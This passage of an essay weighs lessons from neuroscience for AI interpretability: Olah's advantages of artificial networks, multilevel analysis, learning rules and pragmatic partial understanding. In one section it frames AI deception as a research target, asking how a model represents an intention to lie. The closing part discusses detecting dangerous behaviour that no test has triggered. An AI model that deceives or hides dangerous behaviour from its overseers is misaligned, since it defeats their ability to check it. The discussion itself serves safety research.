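Seol also writes that interpretability researchers are "draping correlation maps" over AI models, and includes activation patching among their methods. But activation patching tests causation, because researchers replace a value inside the model and observe how the output changes. The Texas and California swap was a test of this general kind.

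Seol argues more convincingly that the chip study lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles". Engineers have such a theory for chips. Seol wants AI developers to have one too, and proposes that they build models from different kinds of module, such as ones for vision, hearing and working memory, and decide each module's role before training.

Knowing a module's job might tell researchers where to look, but it doesn't explain how the module does that job. Seol praises convolutional networks because their structure suits vision. Yet AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, is among the networks that Lillicrap and Kording said nobody understood well. Flyvis, the model of the fly's visual system, has named cell types and realistic wiring, but training still produced copies that work in different ways.

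### The advantages of studying artificial networks

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave reasons for more optimism in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six advantages of studying artificial networks instead of brains. The table compares each advantage with the neuroscience cases.

| Advantage | Difficulty it would have removed or reduced | Case where it wasn't enough |
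|---|---|---|
| Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs | Uneven recordings of the worm's neurons | The 432-weight network |
| They know the weights as well as the connections | Guesses about signs and strengths in the worm and the fly | The 432-weight network |
| Many units share the same weights, so there are fewer to study | The number of different neurons in a brain | The 432-weight network, which reuses its weights at every step |
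| They can construct an input that strongly activates a chosen unit | Misleading tuning, such as the chip's brightness-tuned transistors | None of the six cases tests this |
| They can remove or edit any part | Imprecise or incomplete interventions in animals | The *Donkey Kong* transistors |
| Everyone can study exactly the same network | Differences between individual worms and crabs | Copies of flyvis that work differently |

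A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a researcher has to understand each detector only once. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 different neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

The fly's visual system similarly has hundreds of nearly identical columns. Lappalainen and colleagues used this repetition to keep the number of free parameters small, which may be one reason their model did so well. A language model also applies the same weights to every token, but each layer still has a great many different units.

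Researchers can separate causes from coincidences by constructing an input. They start with random noise and adjust it until a chosen unit responds strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit detects heads, and if only an ear appears, it probably detects ears. Olah notes that the result also depends on the restrictions researchers place on the image.

A similar search might have shown that the tuning of the chip's transistors to brightness was a coincidence. An experimenter could have looked for programs that made one of these transistors switch rapidly, and would probably have found many that had nothing to do with brightness. Interpretability researchers still make this kind of mistake when they rely on example texts, as Ameisen and colleagues did with some of the addition features.

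Studying the same network lets researchers build on each other's findings. Olah writes that he and his collaborators all know a certain unit in InceptionV1 as a car detector. But these findings may not carry over to other networks, because even networks that perform the same task equally well can have different circuits. Developers also replace their language models often, so researchers may have to redo some of the work for each new model.

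Most of the advantages Olah describes provide facts or make experiments easier, and Jonas and Kording already had several of them. They could record and disable any transistor, they had the complete netlist, and anyone could download the same simulation. They could run only three games, but Benster's objection suggests that their choice of experiments limited them more than their access to the chip. Olah wrote that researchers have "in principle" everything they need to reason through a network and understand it. Nobody has yet done this for the 432-weight network, which is a difficult test of his claim.

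Easy experiments can still help researchers develop concepts by letting them quickly test and reject bad ones. Two groups published conflicting explanations of the card-shuffling networks in 2023, and by 2024 Wu and colleagues had found structure that both had missed. Biologists have rarely been able to settle a disagreement about a neural circuit so quickly.

### Olah's address to neuroscientists

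Olah returned to the comparison in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, but an attendee described it from notes in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to this account, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't work out how the models function, they probably can't do it for brains either. He asked the neuroscientists for help and told them they had "two to three years" to influence AI's effect on the world.

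The attendee agreed that language models are easier to study but thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Many scientists who are mainly interested in intelligent systems have already moved to AI, and those who stayed in neuroscience tend to want to understand animals and brains. The audience doesn't seem to have liked the talk, since they applauded an openly antagonistic question.

Olah's inference may also be too quick. Researchers can get data from a language model more easily than from a brain, but that doesn't make the model easier to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that brains could be easier to understand in some ways, for example if they are strongly modular. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) adds that brains have much sparser connections than artificial networks and must spend energy on computation, which may confine each computation to a small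 area. Gao and colleagues' results give some support to the point about sparse connections, because their sparse language models had much smaller circuits than comparable dense ones.

### Working at several levels at once

People who agree that a wiring diagram isn't enough draw different lessons for AI research. One is to study a model at all three of Marr's levels.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) warn interpretability researchers against starting with the smallest parts and hoping that an explanation will emerge. They quote the verdict that large brain-mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason they give is that a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function. The other is that researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to decide which parts to examine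 and what to look for, so they rely on untested assumptions.

In the neuroscience of speech, for example, researchers had long known where in the brain the relevant circuits were. But they began to understand what each part does only after they had worked out which steps speech processing might require.

Research on AI models has run into a similar problem. Researchers located layers in a language model that carry factual information, but Hase and colleagues found that a fact's location was a poor guide to which layers to edit to change it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps by which the model recalls a fact.

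He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, make a similar case and illustrate it with deception. (This is not the He who compared circuit sizes.) They would ask different questions at each level:

- **Computation:** What counts as lying for an AI model, and what determines whether it lies or tells the truth?
- **Algorithm:** How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how does it combine them?
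- **Implementation:** Which parts of the model carry out these steps, and are they in one place or spread throughout?

He and his colleagues think interpretability research has focused on implementation and neglected computation. A researcher who looks for a "deception feature" without first defining deception may instead find a feature that responds to stories about liars.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, also recommend combining levels of abstraction when studying brains to make AI safer. Detailed simulations of the brain are probably many years away, but more abstract models may leave out details that make people's behaviour robust.

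The earlier cases mostly support the idea that a wiring diagram is easier to interpret when you already know something about what the system does. Chalfie started from a behaviour, and engineers who read netlists know that processors do arithmetic. The methods Jonas and Kording used started from the data and revealed much less.

The lesson is harder to apply to a whole language model. Marr could say exactly what a cash register computes because arithmetic defines it. Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people or grading programs prefer, but neither goal specifies what the model should compute when someone asks about Dallas. Researchers can define the computation for narrow abilities such as addition, and some of their best explanations are of these abilities.

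### Studying the learning rule

Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying how a network learns rather than what it has learned. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think neuroscientists should concentrate on development and learning, which may be much simpler than the resulting brain.

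In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador imagine giving a computer scientist a brain's complete wiring diagram and asking for a program that a single cell could run to grow into that brain. The program has to fit into a genome of about 1 gigabyte and finish within about a year.

The genome's size limit alone prevents it from listing every connection. Identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes 34 bits, so for a trillion synapses, a list of the receiving neurons would take about 4 terabytes, or 4,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring. Kerstjens and Zador found that the limits on size and time lead to solutions resembling those that animals use. They conclude that it may be possible to recover the brain's design by asking how a genome could specify it, rather than by taking the brain apart.

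Looking for these rules is promising for neuroscience because biologists don't yet know all of them. AI researchers already know theirs, since they wrote the training code, but they still don't know how the trained models work. The code contains only a small part of the information in a trained model. Most of it comes from the training data, as Lillicrap and Kording point out, and limiting the size of the code wouldn't limit what a model can learn from the data.

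A simple rule can also have results that nobody can explain. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of very short computer programs where it is extremely hard to tell whether they will ever stop. For somewhat longer programs, it can be impossible to prove formally whether they stop.

Training is a less extreme case, but the same training procedure often produces different mechanisms. All the copies of flyvis came from one procedure, so nobody could have used it to tell which copy they had.

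Lillicrap and Kording make a more modest and more defensible claim. Someone who knows the learning rule, the design and the training goal can change them to get a different network, which is hard to do with the finished weights alone. Gao and colleagues, for example, changed the training procedure to get models with more readable circuits. Researchers in developmental interpretability, which He and colleagues describe as a new field, combine the two approaches by observing how a network's computations form during training.

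### Useful understanding or complete understanding

The remaining lesson is to give up on complete understanding, at least for now, and look for useful partial understanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this pragmatic approach in 2025. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, which Jack Lindsey announced in the team's update on its priorities. The Alignment Research Center still has the more ambitious goal of explaining a network fully enough to calculate how it will perform.

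*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* unintentionally provides one of the better arguments for the pragmatic approach. It describes a thought experiment in which researchers study alien AI systems with 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits it touches. The researchers can't copy, pause or restart the systems. Neuroscientists faced similar conditions and made more progress than most people would expect. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people in 1963.

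According to the essay, powerful AI systems can be much easier to interpret than today's, though some of the neuroscience results may be overstated. But Olds and Milner could not have explained how the rat's brain produces its behaviour. They had found, without a wiring diagram, a place where an intervention has a reliable effect. A developer who wants to detect or suppress one known kind of bad behaviour in an AI model may need little more than that.

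Jain and Lichtman propose a new definition of understanding for neuroscience. They would judge understanding by whether researchers can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate artificial connectomes that nobody can tell from real ones. They expect AI to do much of this work. Their benchmarks resemble the tests of prediction, intervention and replacement, and don't require a short explanation.

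The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes the case for keeping the explanation test. In an experiment it describes, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to work out the forces between the planets, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. It had learned shortcuts that worked on orbits like those in its training data. Newton's single law, by contrast, also covers falling apples and tides, and people can use it to send a rocket to the moon.

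The same concern applies to a tool that predicts an AI model's behaviour without explaining it. The tool may work in situations like those in its training data and fail in others, and its users would have no explanation they could use to predict those failures. This matters most for dangerous behaviour that no test has triggered, which the Alignment Research Center hopes to detect.

A complete explanation would be more reliable in such cases, but so far researchers have come close to one only for very small networks. Developers deciding this year whether to release a model can't wait for a complete explanation. They can use partial tools to look for the dangers they already know about, while research like the Center's continues in case it eventually works on larger models.
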